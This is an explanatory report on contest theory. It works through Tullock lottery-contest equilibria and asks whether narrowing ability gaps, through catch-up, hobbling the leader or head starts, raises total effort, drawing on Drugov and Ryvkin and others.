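# Narrowing Ability Gaps and Total Effort in Contests

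## What a contest is and why gaps in ability matter

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals raise their chance of winning a prize by spending resources they cannot recover. Examples include elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying campaigns, patent races and the race among companies to build the most capable AI systems. Rivals rarely have equal ability, and much of contest theory is about how the gap between them affects their total spending.

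Suppose a company that trails the leader in some technology gets hold of the leader's work, perhaps by stealing it, and the gap narrows. Do the two companies now spend more in total on winning? Would total spending have risen by more if a new rival had entered the race instead? The usual answer to the first question is yes, on the grounds that a close race gives both sides a reason to try hard. To check that answer, we first need to define some terms.

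### The parts of a contest

A raffle is a simple contest. Two neighbors buy tickets for a bicycle, the organizer draws one ticket, and neither neighbor gets any money back. Drug development has the same structure. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pharmaceutical companies that invest billions of dollars in a new drug, knowing that only the first to invent it wins the exclusive right to sell it.

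The *prize* is whatever the winner gets, such as the bicycle or the exclusive right to the drug. Setting its value at 1 makes every other quantity a fraction of the prize.

The *contest success function* is the rule that turns contestants' efforts into chances of winning. In the raffle, each person's chance equals their share of the tickets, so a neighbor who holds 30 of the 50 tickets has a 60 percent chance. Nobody knows the exact rule in a drug race, so economists have to assume one, and much of what they conclude depends on which one they pick.

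*Effective effort* is effort measured by how much it counts towards winning. A contestant's ability is represented by their *unit cost*, the cost of one unit of effective effort. *Spending* is the resources used up, or unit cost times effective effort. The leader has a unit cost of 1 and the laggard has a unit cost of c. If c is 2, the laggard needs two dollars' worth of experiments to make the progress the leader makes with one dollar. When both spend 0.3, the leader produces 0.3 units of effective effort and the laggard produces 0.15, so under the raffle rule the leader wins two times out of three.

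*Leveling* means any change that narrows the ability gap among existing contestants. *Catch-up* is leveling in which the laggard improves and the leader stays as it was, which is roughly what a theft of technology does. But stolen technology can help in more than one way. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, a survey of the field, give a formula that separates them:

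x = αe + θ

Here e is the effort a contestant puts in, x is how much it counts, α is the contestant's ability (a higher α means a lower unit cost), and θ is a *head start*, progress that counts towards winning and needs no new effort. If a stolen design makes the laggard's engineers more productive from then on, α goes up. If the thieves steal a finished component without making the engineers more productive, θ goes up instead. Of the two, only a higher α makes further effort more worthwhile in itself.

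A contestant's best level of effort depends on the other contestant's effort. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) illustrates this with Alan and Bob, who buy lottery tickets. Every ticket Bob buys changes what a given number of tickets is worth to Alan. Economists deal with this mutual dependence by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of efforts, one for each contestant, from which no contestant can gain by changing only its own effort.

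A small calculation shows what this means. Take two equally able rivals, each with unit cost 1, who compete under the raffle rule and spend 0.25 each. Each wins half the time, so each expects a net gain of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. Now let one of them deviate:

- If it raises its spending to 0.35, its chance of winning goes up to 0.35/0.60, or about 58 percent, but its net gain falls to about 0.23.
- If it cuts its spending to 0.15, its chance drops to 0.15/0.40, or 37.5 percent, and its net gain falls to about 0.23 again.

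Neither move pays, and the same goes for every other change, so 0.25 each is the equilibrium.

The two rivals in this example spend 0.5 between them, half the value of the prize. Total spending divided by the value of the prize is called *rent dissipation*. ("Rent" is the economists' word for a return above what the same resources could earn in their next best use.) *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) shows that n equal rivals together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, so a large group spends nearly all of it trying to win.

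### Tullock's lottery contest

The raffle rule has a formal name. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the *lottery contest* in 1980 in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, as a model of rivals competing for political favors. If two contestants make effective efforts x₁ and x₂, the first wins with probability

p₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

and its expected payoff is p₁ minus its spending. With more contestants, the denominator is the sum of everyone's effective effort.

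Two other models are common in this literature. In an *all-pay auction*, the contestant who makes the most effort always wins, and no one recovers the effort they made. In the tournament model from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, an employer pays workers by the rank of their output, which is effort plus a random shock, so the hardest worker can lose through bad luck. Suppose two equally able rivals make efforts of 0.3 and 0.2. The first wins 60 percent of the time in a lottery contest and every time in an all-pay auction. In the tournament, the first rival's chance of winning depends on the size of the shocks.

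The first two models belong to one family. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) describes a general Tullock contest, which raises each contestant's effort to some power and makes their chance of winning equal to their share of the total. A power of 0 gives a pure random draw, a power of 1 gives the lottery contest, and as the power grows without limit the contest approaches an all-pay auction. Luck matters less as the power rises, so it matters more in the lottery contest than in the all-pay auction.

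Convenience is one reason to use this form, but there are better ones. Some real contests follow the rule almost exactly. Bitcoin miners race to solve a computational puzzle, and a miner's chance of winning the next reward is close to its share of the computing power. The case is less direct for research races. He and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Baye and Hoppe, who found conditions under which innovation tournaments and patent races are strategically equivalent to Tullock contests. There is also a theoretical reason. In 1996 Stergios Skaperdas proved that only the Tullock family satisfies a handful of plausible requirements, including that more effort raises a contestant's chance of winning, and that the chances don't depend on contestants' names or on whether effort is measured in dollars or cents.

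One of the requirements is that if a contestant drops out, the chances of the others keep the same ratio to one another. This is a stronger assumption than it looks. Corchón gives a counterexample from a football league with three teams. Team 1 always takes more points from Team 2 than it gives up. Team 3 always loses to Team 2, but it beats Team 1 twice in half of all seasons and loses to it twice in the other half. On total points, Team 1 and Team 2 each win the league half the time. Without Team 3, Team 1 would win every season. So a rival with no chance of winning can still determine who wins, which the lottery contest rules out. This matters for any comparison between a stronger laggard and an additional rival, because the lottery rule assumes that a newcomer leaves the relative odds among existing contestants unchanged.

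### The discouragement effect

In the standard account, a wide ability gap reduces effort on both sides. The weaker side cuts back because it sees that it will probably lose and that a little more effort would do little to change that. The stronger side can then relax too, because its rival is no longer pressing. Economists call the resulting fall in total effort the *discouragement effect*. The same reasoning supports leveling, since narrowing the gap gives both sides a reason to try harder.

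The two equal rivals from before can act it out. Each starts at 0.25. Now let one of them fall behind, so that its unit cost doubles to 2. As long as the leader stays at 0.25, the laggard does best by cutting its effective effort to about 0.10, because each unit costs twice as much as it did and adds no more to its chance of winning. The leader now faces 0.10 instead of 0.25, and its own best choice slips to about 0.22. Further adjustments are small. Total effective effort has gone from 0.50 to roughly a third of the prize, and most of the drop comes from the laggard. (Counted as spending, the laggard's cut is much milder, from 0.25 to about 0.21, since it pays double for every unit.)

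For a long time, surveys of the field presented it as settled that total effort is lower when rivals are unequal. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) collects examples. A 2015 survey of contest experiments by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta treats the effect as an established theoretical result. A 2019 review by Fu and Wu calls it well known that "a more level playing field tends to fuel competition." Papers still make the claim, though they now tend to qualify it. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2023), in a paper on the design of contests between unequal rivals, call the effect a "well-known theoretical result" and add in a footnote that it is not universal.

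Drugov and Ryvkin argue that, at least in contests without a time dimension, the effect has "no robust theoretical foundation", since its direction can depend on the model and on what one means by a wider gap. The final version of their paper was published in the *Review of Economic Design* in September 2025. In a milder 2023 survey, Chowdhury and colleagues also call the matter debatable and set out arguments on both sides. The account above is therefore correct for the lottery contest with two rivals and these particular costs, but it is not a general law.

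### Effort that is wanted and effort that is wasted

Leveling that raises total effort is not necessarily good. The two are easy to confuse in much of the literature, because the typical contest there has a designer, such as an employer or a sports league, who wants as much effort as possible. But many contests have no designer, and in many others nobody outside the contest should want more effort.

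If two salespeople competing for a bonus both double their effort, the firm sells more, whoever wins. But if an arms race is a lottery contest and both countries double their military effort, they spend more without changing either one's chance of winning. Lobbying for a monopoly works the same way. Corchón distinguishes contests by whether they produce anything useful to society. A planner concerned with social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights, but might well subsidize research and development. The *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics* similarly distinguishes profit seeking in markets, which creates value, from rent seeking in politics, which uses up resources to move existing wealth around.

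Bitcoin mining shows how much energy a contest can use. He and colleagues quote a 2019 estimate that one cryptocurrency transaction uses about 80,000 times as much energy as a credit card transaction, and they attribute this to miners competing for computing power.

Even where effort is welcome, total effort may be the wrong measure. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, imagine two organizers. A sales manager cares about everybody's performance, while the organizer of a public tender or an innovation tournament wants the single best entry and gets little value from the losers' work. A change that makes the weaker contestants try harder helps the sales manager, but it hurts the organizer of the tender if it also makes the strongest contestant ease off.

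More effort in a research race can bring a cure sooner, but it can also mean that several laboratories run the same experiments. If the technology is dangerous and haste makes accidents more likely, a rise in total effort may be undesirable. "Raises total effort" is therefore best read as a statement about quantity, since whether the increase is good depends on the case.

### The order of the steps

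An analyst judging a particular case can start with two contestants and calculate total effort before and after the gap narrows. The next step is to decide what "ability" means in that case and whether the total that matters is effective effort or spending, since the choice can change the answer. The analyst can then add more contestants and check which of them are *active*, meaning that they make some effort in equilibrium.

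All of that depends on assumptions about luck, costs and what the rivals know about each other, so the report varies those next. It then lets the race run over time and allows for *leakage*, a continuing flow of the leader's results to a rival that did not pay for them. Comparing a laggard's catch-up with the arrival of a new rival makes sense only after those steps, as does testing the predictions against experiments and field data. The report then turns to the theft of an AI developer's technology and checks the predictions against models built specifically for AI races.

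## Calculating what a narrower gap does to two contestants

The lottery contest between a leader and one laggard has an exact solution that takes only a little calculus to find. The leader's effective effort is x₁ and the laggard's is x₂. As before, the prize is worth 1 and the unit costs are 1 for the leader and c for the laggard, with c at least 1.

### Solving for the equilibrium

The leader's expected payoff is its chance of winning minus its spending:

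x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

The leader gains from adding effort as long as the next unit adds more to its chance of winning than the unit costs. It does best to stop where the two are equal. The next unit adds x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², the derivative of the first term, and costs 1. Economists call the resulting equation the leader's *first-order condition*:

x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1

The laggard faces the same trade-off, except that each unit costs c:

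x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c

An equilibrium has to satisfy both equations at once, and four steps give the solution.

1. Add the two equations. The left side becomes (x₁ + x₂)/(x₁ + x₂)², or 1/(x₁ + x₂), and the right side becomes 1 + c. Total effective effort is therefore 1/(1 + c).
2. Divide the laggard's equation by the leader's. This gives x₁/x₂ = c, so the leader produces c times as much effective effort as the laggard and wins with chance c/(1 + c).
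3. Split the total in that proportion. The leader's effective effort is c/(1 + c)² and the laggard's is 1/(1 + c)².
4. Multiply each by its unit cost. The leader spends c/(1 + c)², and so does the laggard, which makes total spending 2c/(1 + c)².

Corchón proves that a lottery contest with constant unit costs has only one equilibrium. The proof implies that with two contestants, neither drops out, however wide the gap. If the weaker one did, the leader could cut its effort to almost nothing, and then even a very weak rival could gain a good chance of winning with little effort.

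The table applies the formulas to five gaps.

| Laggard's unit cost (c) | Leader's chance of winning | Total effective effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0.091 | 0.165 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.400 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both totals rise as the gap narrows, so the usual claim about leveling holds here, but the size of the effect depends heavily on where the laggard starts. Halving the laggard's unit cost from 4 to 2 raises total spending by 39 percent, while halving it again, from 2 to 1, raises spending by only 12.5 percent. When the two contestants are nearly equal, narrowing the gap further barely changes total spending, which is already 0.499 when the laggard's unit cost is 10 percent above the leader's.

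Effective effort doesn't flatten out in the same way. The first halving raises it by 67 percent and the second by 50 percent, so narrowing a wide gap still brings a proportionally larger gain, but closing the last of a narrow gap also makes a difference.

### Why both sides spend the same

In this model, the laggard spends the same amount as the leader, even when its chance of winning is one in eleven. Multiplying each contestant's first-order condition by that contestant's own effort shows that each spends the product of their two chances of winning. When c is 4, each spends 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

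This also explains why total spending changes little near equality, since 0.6 × 0.4 is 0.24 and 0.5 × 0.5 is only 0.25. Anyone who accepts the model and thinks the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning can roughly estimate total spending as 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent of the prize, without knowing either contestant's costs.

Corchón shows that equal spending extends a little beyond the lottery contest, to any two contestants with constant unit costs and equal prize values whose chances of winning depend only on the ratio of their efforts. Baik (2004) proved in *Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions* that if the contestants value the prize differently, each spends the same fraction of what the prize is worth to it. That fraction is never more than a half.

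Equal spending is unlikely in a real contest, however. Adding a third contestant is enough to break the pattern. Drugov and Ryvkin call a version of this model, in which the two efforts are always equal, a "knife-edge case". In most other models they examine, a wider gap raises one side's effort and lowers the other's.

### How each side responds to the other

The formulas give the total, but they hide how the two sides get there. Solving each first-order condition for the contestant's own effort gives its *best response*, the effort that maximizes its payoff for a given effort by the rival:

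leader: x₁ = √x₂ − x₂

laggard: x₂ = √(x₁/c) − x₁

The leader's best response rises and then falls as the laggard's effort increases. It is 0.16 at a laggard effort of 0.04, peaks at 0.25 at an effort of 0.25, and falls to 0.21 at an effort of 0.49. The laggard's best response also rises and then falls, but it peaks at a lower level of rival effort. In equilibrium, the leader is on the rising part of its curve and the laggard is on the falling part.

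Now suppose the laggard narrows the gap, with its c falling from 4 to 2. At the start, the leader's effective effort is 0.16 and the laggard's is 0.04. If the leader stayed at 0.16, the laggard would triple its effort to about 0.123. The leader's best response to that is 0.228, which leads the laggard to ease back to 0.110. After a few smaller adjustments, the leader settles at 0.222 and the laggard at 0.111. Half of the extra spending comes from the leader, whose ability hasn't changed.

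At the start, the leader's next unit of effort adds to its chance of winning at a rate of 1, which equals the unit's cost. If the laggard raises its effort to 0.10 while the leader's stays the same, that rate rises to about 1.48, so the leader gains by adding effort.

For the laggard it works the other way. At the start, its next unit of effort adds to its chance of winning at a rate of 4, again equal to its cost. If the leader raises its effort to 0.22, the laggard's rate falls to about 3.25, because each unit it adds is now a smaller share of a larger total. Its last units of effort then add less than they cost.

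Economists call a contestant with a better than even chance of winning the *favorite* and its rival the *underdog*. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987), Avinash Dixit analyzed contests in which one side can commit to its effort before the other chooses. Each side wants its rival to exert less effort. To achieve this, a favorite commits to more effort than in the ordinary equilibrium, while an underdog commits to less to avoid provoking the favorite.

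With c at 1.5, the efforts are easy to work out:

| Who moves first | Leader's effective effort | Laggard's effective effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.480 |
| Leader | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.563 |
| Laggard | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.389 |

*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested the idea in a laboratory. Favorites who moved first did overcommit, and underdogs often chose their best response.

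If the contestants can choose the order themselves, both prefer the laggard to go first. In the example, the leader's expected net gain is then 0.444, compared with 0.375 if it goes first and 0.36 if both move at once. The laggard gets 0.167, slightly more than the 0.16 it gets when both move at once. This fits the finding in Baik (1994), *Effort Levels in Contests with Two Asymmetric Players*, that when rivals announce their timing before choosing their efforts, an uneven contest produces less effort than the ordinary equilibrium, while an even contest produces the same amount. Leveling therefore adds more effort when contestants choose the order. Closing the gap from 1.5 to 1 raises total effort from 0.389 to 0.5, compared with a rise from 0.48 to 0.5 when both move at once.

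Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, finds these responses in a broad family of contests that includes the lottery contest and the usual versions of Lazear and Rosen's tournament. In this family, effort improves a contestant's odds of a good performance, and the best performance wins. Both contestants exert less effort when the underdog gets weaker. When the favorite gets stronger, it exerts more effort and the underdog exerts less. These results require both rivals to face the same kind of luck, and they can fail if, say, one product developer takes riskier gambles than the other. Even within the family, Kirkegaard finds no general rule for total effort, because the results give the direction of each response but not its size.

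In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) question how contestants are assumed to respond to each other's effort. In the lottery contest, more effort by whoever is ahead always makes the other side's next unit of effort less effective. They call this *suppression* and attribute it to the form of the rule, whatever the facts of the case. In a research race with weak patent protection, the front-runner's discoveries may spread through imitation and staff moves and make the trailing firm's research more productive, which they call *empowerment*. Because the two chances of winning add up to 1, the leader's response also reverses, and a more active laggard gives the leader a reason to ease off. This is a serious limit on the calculation, because half of the increase in the catch-up example came from the leader's response.

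Some evidence also goes against the prediction that a wider gap makes the stronger contestant try less hard. In the darts matches that Brox and Goller studied, stronger players did slightly better when the gap was wider.

### When the rivals value the prize differently

So far the prize has been worth the same to both sides, which is often unrealistic. Baik's 1994 paper gives the example of a monopolist and a newcomer competing for a patent on a substitute product. The patent is worth less to the newcomer, because it would have to share the market after winning, while the monopolist would keep its monopoly.

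Unit cost and prize value affect a contestant's choice of effective effort only through their ratio, so doubling the value has the same effect on it as halving the unit cost. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, studied changes in value in Tullock contests where luck can matter more or less than in the lottery version. As before, raising the underdog's valuation makes both contestants increase their effort, while raising the favorite's valuation increases the favorite's effort but reduces the underdog's.

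Baik let ability and valuation differ at the same time and measured effort in the same units as the prize, so Baik's effort is what this report calls spending. As one side's ability varies, total spending peaks in what Baik calls the *even contest*, where both sides have the same chance of winning. The two sides need not be equally able. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, call such a contest balanced because one side's strength exactly offsets the other's motivation.

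Suppose the prize is worth 1 to the leader and 2 to the laggard. Total spending is then 6c/(c + 2)², which gives:

- 0.667 when c is 4 and the leader wins two times out of three
- 0.75 when c is 2 and the chances are even
- 0.667 again when c is 1 and the laggard wins two times out of three

For this laggard, who values the prize more than the leader does, catching up raises total spending only until c falls to 2. Further catch-up lowers total spending, although total effective effort rises throughout. In the patent example, the leader values the prize more. If it is worth 2 to the leader and 1 to the laggard, total spending rises from 0.48 at c = 2 to 0.667 at c = 1, and would keep rising until the laggard was twice as able as the leader.

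Changes in valuation are harder to summarize. Baik proved that as one contestant values the prize more, total spending rises until the contest is even, but may then rise or fall. When c = 4 and both contestants value the prize at 1, the leader and the laggard each spend 0.16. If the prize becomes worth 10 to the leader alone, the leader's spending rises to 0.238, but the laggard's falls to 0.024, and the total falls from 0.32 to 0.262. If the two were equally able, the same change would raise the total from 0.5 to 0.909.

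An analyst therefore has to compare the contestants' chances of winning as well as their abilities. If the less able contestant is already the favorite because it wants the prize more, raising its ability widens the gap in the chances of winning.

### Helping the laggard or hobbling the leader

Besides catch-up, the other way to level a contest is to make the leader worse, for example by breaking its equipment or requiring it to do every test twice. To compare the two, let the leader's unit cost be k instead of 1. The same four steps give a total effective effort of 1/(k + c) and total spending of 2kc/(k + c)².

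| | Leader's unit cost | Laggard's unit cost | Total effective effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| Help the laggard | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Hobble the leader | 2 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Both policies make the contest perfectly even and raise spending by the same amount, but helping the laggard raises total effective effort by half, while hobbling the leader cuts it by a quarter. Hobbling lowers the leader's effective effort from 0.222 to 0.125, but the laggard, now facing a weaker rival, raises theirs only from 0.111 to 0.125.

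In the formulas, total spending depends only on the ratio of the two unit costs, so a given change in that ratio has the same effect whichever contestant's cost changes. Total effective effort depends on the sum of the costs, so it rises whenever either contestant becomes more able, even if the gap widens. If the original leader halved its unit cost to 0.5, total effective effort would rise to 0.4 and total spending would fall to 0.32. In this version of the model, catch-up raises total effective effort because the laggard becomes more able, not because the gap narrows. Other ways of modeling ability can give a different answer.

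A sponsor with money to spend on lowering contestants' costs faces a related choice. Thomas and Wang (2017), in *Marginal Subsidies in Tullock Contests*, ask whether an organization such as the US Department of Defense should subsidize the weaker or the stronger contractor if it wants the most total effort. In a lottery contest, a small budget should go entirely to the weaker one, and a large budget should go to both. (When luck plays a large enough part, subsidizing the stronger one is better.)

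The starting position in the table suggests why the subsidy goes to the laggard first. A small cut in unit cost raises total effective effort by the same amount whichever side gets it. But the sponsor pays the subsidy on every unit the recipient produces, and the laggard produces half as many units as the leader, so the same cut costs the sponsor half as much.

Nti (2004), in *Maximum Efforts in Contests with Asymmetric Valuations*, offers some support for hobbling. The paper finds that a designer who wants as much effort as possible should discount the effort of the contestant who values the prize more, which makes that contestant compete harder. But the discount applies to the scoring and leaves the contestant's real productivity unchanged. Suppose a sales manager counts each of the leader's sales as half a sale when awarding the bonus. The incentives are the same as in the bottom row of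 the table, and each side spends 0.25. The leader's real output is 0.25, because the firm still benefits fully from each sale, and the laggard's is 0.125. Together they produce 0.375, more than the 0.333 at the start but less than the 0.5 the firm would get if the laggard became as able as the leader.

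## Choosing how to define ability and what to count as effort

When the weaker contestant improves, the gap in ability narrows, but the average ability of the two contestants also rises. To measure the effect of the narrower gap alone, an analyst has to separate these two changes.

Drugov and Ryvkin base their critique of the discouragement effect on this distinction. They analyze contests between two rivals who know each other's abilities and choose their efforts at the same time, under rules that treat both alike. Each contestant has a *type*, a number that is higher for a stronger contestant. The type can represent productivity, how much the contestant values the prize, or a head start.

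### Relative and absolute types

One can classify a contest by giving both contestants the same type and then raising both types together. If total effort stays the same, the contest has *relative types*, and only the comparison between the contestants matters. If total effort changes, the contest has *absolute types*.

Suppose the type multiplies effort, as α does in the formula x = αe + θ, and each unit of effort costs 1. Doubling both contestants' multipliers does not change their chances of winning for any pair of efforts, so neither has a reason to change its effort, and the types are relative. If the type is instead the value of the prize, doubling it for both contestants doubles their total effort, so the types are absolute.

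Unit costs are harder to classify as relative or absolute types. Drugov and Ryvkin treat a multiplier on effort as a relative type and the marginal cost of effort as an absolute type. Yet a contestant with a multiplier of 0.5 is in the same position as one with a unit cost of 2, because both must spend 2 for each unit of progress. The two versions differ only in what they add up as effort, which is spending in the multiplier version and effective effort, meaning what counts towards winning, in the unit-cost version. The same lottery contest therefore has relative types if the analyst counts spending and absolute types if the analyst counts effective effort.

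### When only the comparison matters

With relative types, total effort usually depends on a single number, such as the ratio of the two abilities, τ. In the lottery contest with multipliers, total spending is 2τ/(1 + τ)², which rises with τ until the contestants are equal at τ = 1 and then falls.

Drugov and Ryvkin call a contest *surely more heterogeneous* if the stronger contestant has become stronger, or the weaker one weaker, and neither has moved in the opposite direction. They prove that such a change lowers total effort if the curve is a hill with its top at equality, and raises it if the curve is a valley with its lowest point there. The curve is flat at equality in both cases, which is why closing an already narrow gap hardly changed total spending in the lottery contest.

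A valley may seem unlikely, but a version of Lazear and Rosen's tournament produces one. Each contestant's output is its effort times a multiplier, plus a random shock, and the higher output wins. The leader's multiplier is τ and the laggard's is 1/τ. The difference between the two shocks is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and an effort of e costs e²/2. The leader then wins with probability

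1/2 + (τe₁ − e₂/τ)/2

One more unit of effort raises the leader's chance of winning by τ/2, whatever the laggard does. The marginal cost of effort is e₁, so the leader chooses e₁ = τ/2. By the same reasoning, the laggard chooses e₂ = 1/(2τ).

| | Equal contestants (τ = 1) | Unequal contestants (τ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Laggard's effort | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Total effort | 1.000 | 1.025 |
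| Leader's chance of winning | 50% | 73% |

Inequality raises total effort here because neither side responds to the other. The laggard cuts back only because its own effort has become less productive, and a weaker rival gives the leader no reason to relax. (Drugov and Ryvkin's own version has half as wide a range of luck. The laggard's expected payoff is then negative, so it would do better to make no effort. Doubling the range fixes this.)

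The multipliers 1.25 and 0.8 average 1.025, so one could attribute the whole increase to higher average productivity. With multipliers of 1.25 and 0.75, total effort would be exactly 1, the same as under equality. *Biased Contests for Symmetric Players* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2016) avoids this problem with an example in which the multipliers always average 1 and the cost function rises less steeply. With that cost function and the wider range of luck, multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 raise total effort from 0.50 to 0.52. *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests* (Ryvkin, 2013) shows that the shape of the cost function can also determine the direction of the effect in other contests.

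So inequality can raise effort even when average ability stays the same. A classification of models can't show how often this happens in practice, and Drugov and Ryvkin acknowledge that a model with a discouragement effect may be the one that describes reality well.

### When average ability matters too

With absolute types, total effort in an unequal contest equals that of a contest between two equal contestants whose shared type is some average of the actual types. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that each contest has exactly one such average, called a *generalized mean*, provided total effort always rises, or always falls, when either contestant's type rises.

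In a lottery contest where two players value the prize differently, at t₁ and t₂, total effort is half the harmonic mean of those values. The harmonic mean is 2/(1/t₁ + 1/t₂). If the prize is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard, the harmonic mean is 0.667 and total effort is 0.333. The harmonic mean is lower than the arithmetic mean of 0.75 because it gives more weight to the smaller value.

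To study the effect of inequality in such a contest, an analyst has to hold some average constant while moving the types apart, and the result depends on which average the analyst chooses.

When two contestants both value the prize at 0.75, total effort is 0.375. If their values are instead 1 and 0.5, the arithmetic mean is the same, but total effort falls to 0.333, which is a discouragement effect. Total effective effort is the same in each case if the types are productivities (units of progress per dollar).

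Ability can also be measured by unit cost, in dollars per unit of progress. Two contestants with unit costs of 1.5 each produce the same total effective effort, 1/3, as a pair with unit costs of 1 and 2, because the total depends only on the sum of the costs. A rule that raised the leader's unit cost by 0.5 and lowered the laggard's by 0.5 would therefore close the gap without changing total effective effort. The discouragement effect that appears when the analyst averages units per dollar disappears when the analyst averages dollars per unit.

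Drugov and Ryvkin's general result covers both cases. If total effort rises with ability, greater inequality lowers total effort when the average held constant gives more weight to the stronger contestant than the contest's own average does, and raises it when the average held constant gives more weight to the weaker contestant. They add that averages of both kinds exist in most familiar models, so an analyst can get either result by choosing which average to hold constant.

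This last point is weaker than it sounds, because it is hard to see why anyone would hold the average of the squared unit costs constant. Doing so would make leveling reduce total effective effort in the lottery contest. Unit costs of 1 and 2 would each become 1.58, and total effective effort would fall from 0.333 to 0.316. The contrast between productivity and unit cost is a more serious problem for the usual claim, since both are ordinary ways to describe ability.

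### Splitting a catch-up into two parts

When a laggard actually catches up, none of these averages stays constant, because the laggard improves while the leader stays the same. Drugov and Ryvkin suggest treating such a change as two separate steps. Suppose the leader values the prize at 1, and the laggard's valuation rises from 0.5 to 1.

1. Close the gap but keep the arithmetic mean the same, so that both contestants value the prize at 0.75. Total effort rises from 0.333 to 0.375.
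2. Raise both values from 0.75 to 1. Total effort rises from 0.375 to 0.5.

Only the first step is leveling in the strict sense, and it accounts for a quarter of the increase. The other three quarters would also occur between contestants who had always been equal if both began to value the prize more.

If the leader's type is 1 and the laggard's is b, the whole catch-up adds (1 − b)/(2(1 + b)) to total effort, of which leveling contributes (1 − b)²/(4(1 + b)). Leveling's share is therefore (1 − b)/2, which is 45 percent when b is 0.1, only 5 percent when b is 0.9, and always less than half. When two rivals are already close, nearly all of the extra effort comes from higher average ability.

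The split depends partly on the analyst's accounting choices. If both values rise by 0.25 before the gap closes rather than after, leveling adds 0.031 instead of 0.042. If the types are productivities and the analyst holds the average unit cost constant, leveling adds nothing. An analyst who reports a split should therefore say which average stayed constant and which step came first.

The result is quite different when effort is measured as spending. If ability multiplies effort and a unit of effort costs both contestants the same, closing the ability gap raises total spending from 0.444 to 0.5. Raising both abilities after that leaves total spending unchanged, so the whole increase is due to leveling.

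Drugov and Ryvkin also give an example at the other extreme, a lottery in which the type t measures how much a contestant's own effort can influence the outcome. If only one contestant makes an effort, that contestant wins with probability (1 + t)/2, which is certainty when t = 1 and an even chance when t = 0. Total spending in this contest is (t₁ + t₂)/4, so it depends only on the average type.

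| What the type stands for | What the analyst counts | Types 1 and 0.5 | Types 0.75 each | Types 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | Spending | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Productivity | Effective effort | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Productivity | Spending | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Influence on the outcome | Spending | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.500 |

In every row, full catch-up raises the total. The part due to leveling ranges from none of the increase to all of it.

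### When the advantage is a head start

Total effort can fall if the laggard catches up by gaining a head start. Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2018) solved the lottery contest with head starts in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*. In their model, a contestant's *score* is its effective effort plus its head start, and its chance of winning is its share of the total score.

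If both contestants have a unit cost of 1, the first-order conditions are the same as before, with scores in place of efforts. The solution is a score of 0.25 each, whatever the head starts are. A contestant that already has 0.2 adds only 0.05. The total score is always 1/2, so total new effort is

1/2 − (θ₁ + θ₂)

Suppose the leader has a head start of 0.2 and the laggard has none. The leader adds 0.05 of effort and the laggard adds 0.25, for a total of 0.30. If the laggard steals a finished component that gives it a head start of 0.2 as well, the two are equal in every respect. Each then adds 0.05, for a total of 0.10, which is a third of the earlier total.

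The theft doesn't change either side's chance of winning, which was already 50 percent. It raises the laggard's expected net gain from 0.25 to 0.45 by cutting its costs by 0.2, and the leader's stays at 0.45.

Leveling in the strict sense has no effect here. If each contestant had a head start of 0.1, new effort would be 0.30, the same as with head starts of 0.2 and zero. In Drugov and Ryvkin's terms, head starts in a lottery contest are absolute types, and total effort falls as their arithmetic mean rises, so the whole drop from 0.30 to 0.10 comes from the higher average.

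The formula works only if neither head start is above 0.25. A contestant with a larger head start makes no effort, so its rival responds to a fixed score. If the leader has a head start of 0.36 and the laggard has none, the laggard's best effort is √0.36 − 0.36 = 0.24. This is all the new effort in the contest, whereas the formula would give 0.14.

When the laggard starts with a unit cost of 2 and no head start, the two kinds of theft move total effective effort and total spending in opposite directions. As before, stealing know-how that lowers the laggard's unit cost to 1 raises total effective effort from 0.333 to 0.5 and spending from 0.444 to 0.5. Stealing a component worth 0.05 instead lowers them to 0.283 and 0.344. Both contestants still aim for the scores they would choose without theft, 0.222 and 0.111, but the laggard needs to add only 0.061 to the component to reach its score.

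Franke and colleagues found an exception for very weak laggards. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. Without head starts, total effort is 0.167. If the laggard gets a head start of 0.25, it stops making an effort, but the leader raises its effort from 0.139 to 0.25 because it now faces a much stronger opponent. With two contestants, a well-chosen head start can raise total effort in this way only if the prize is worth more than three times as much to the leader as to the laggard.

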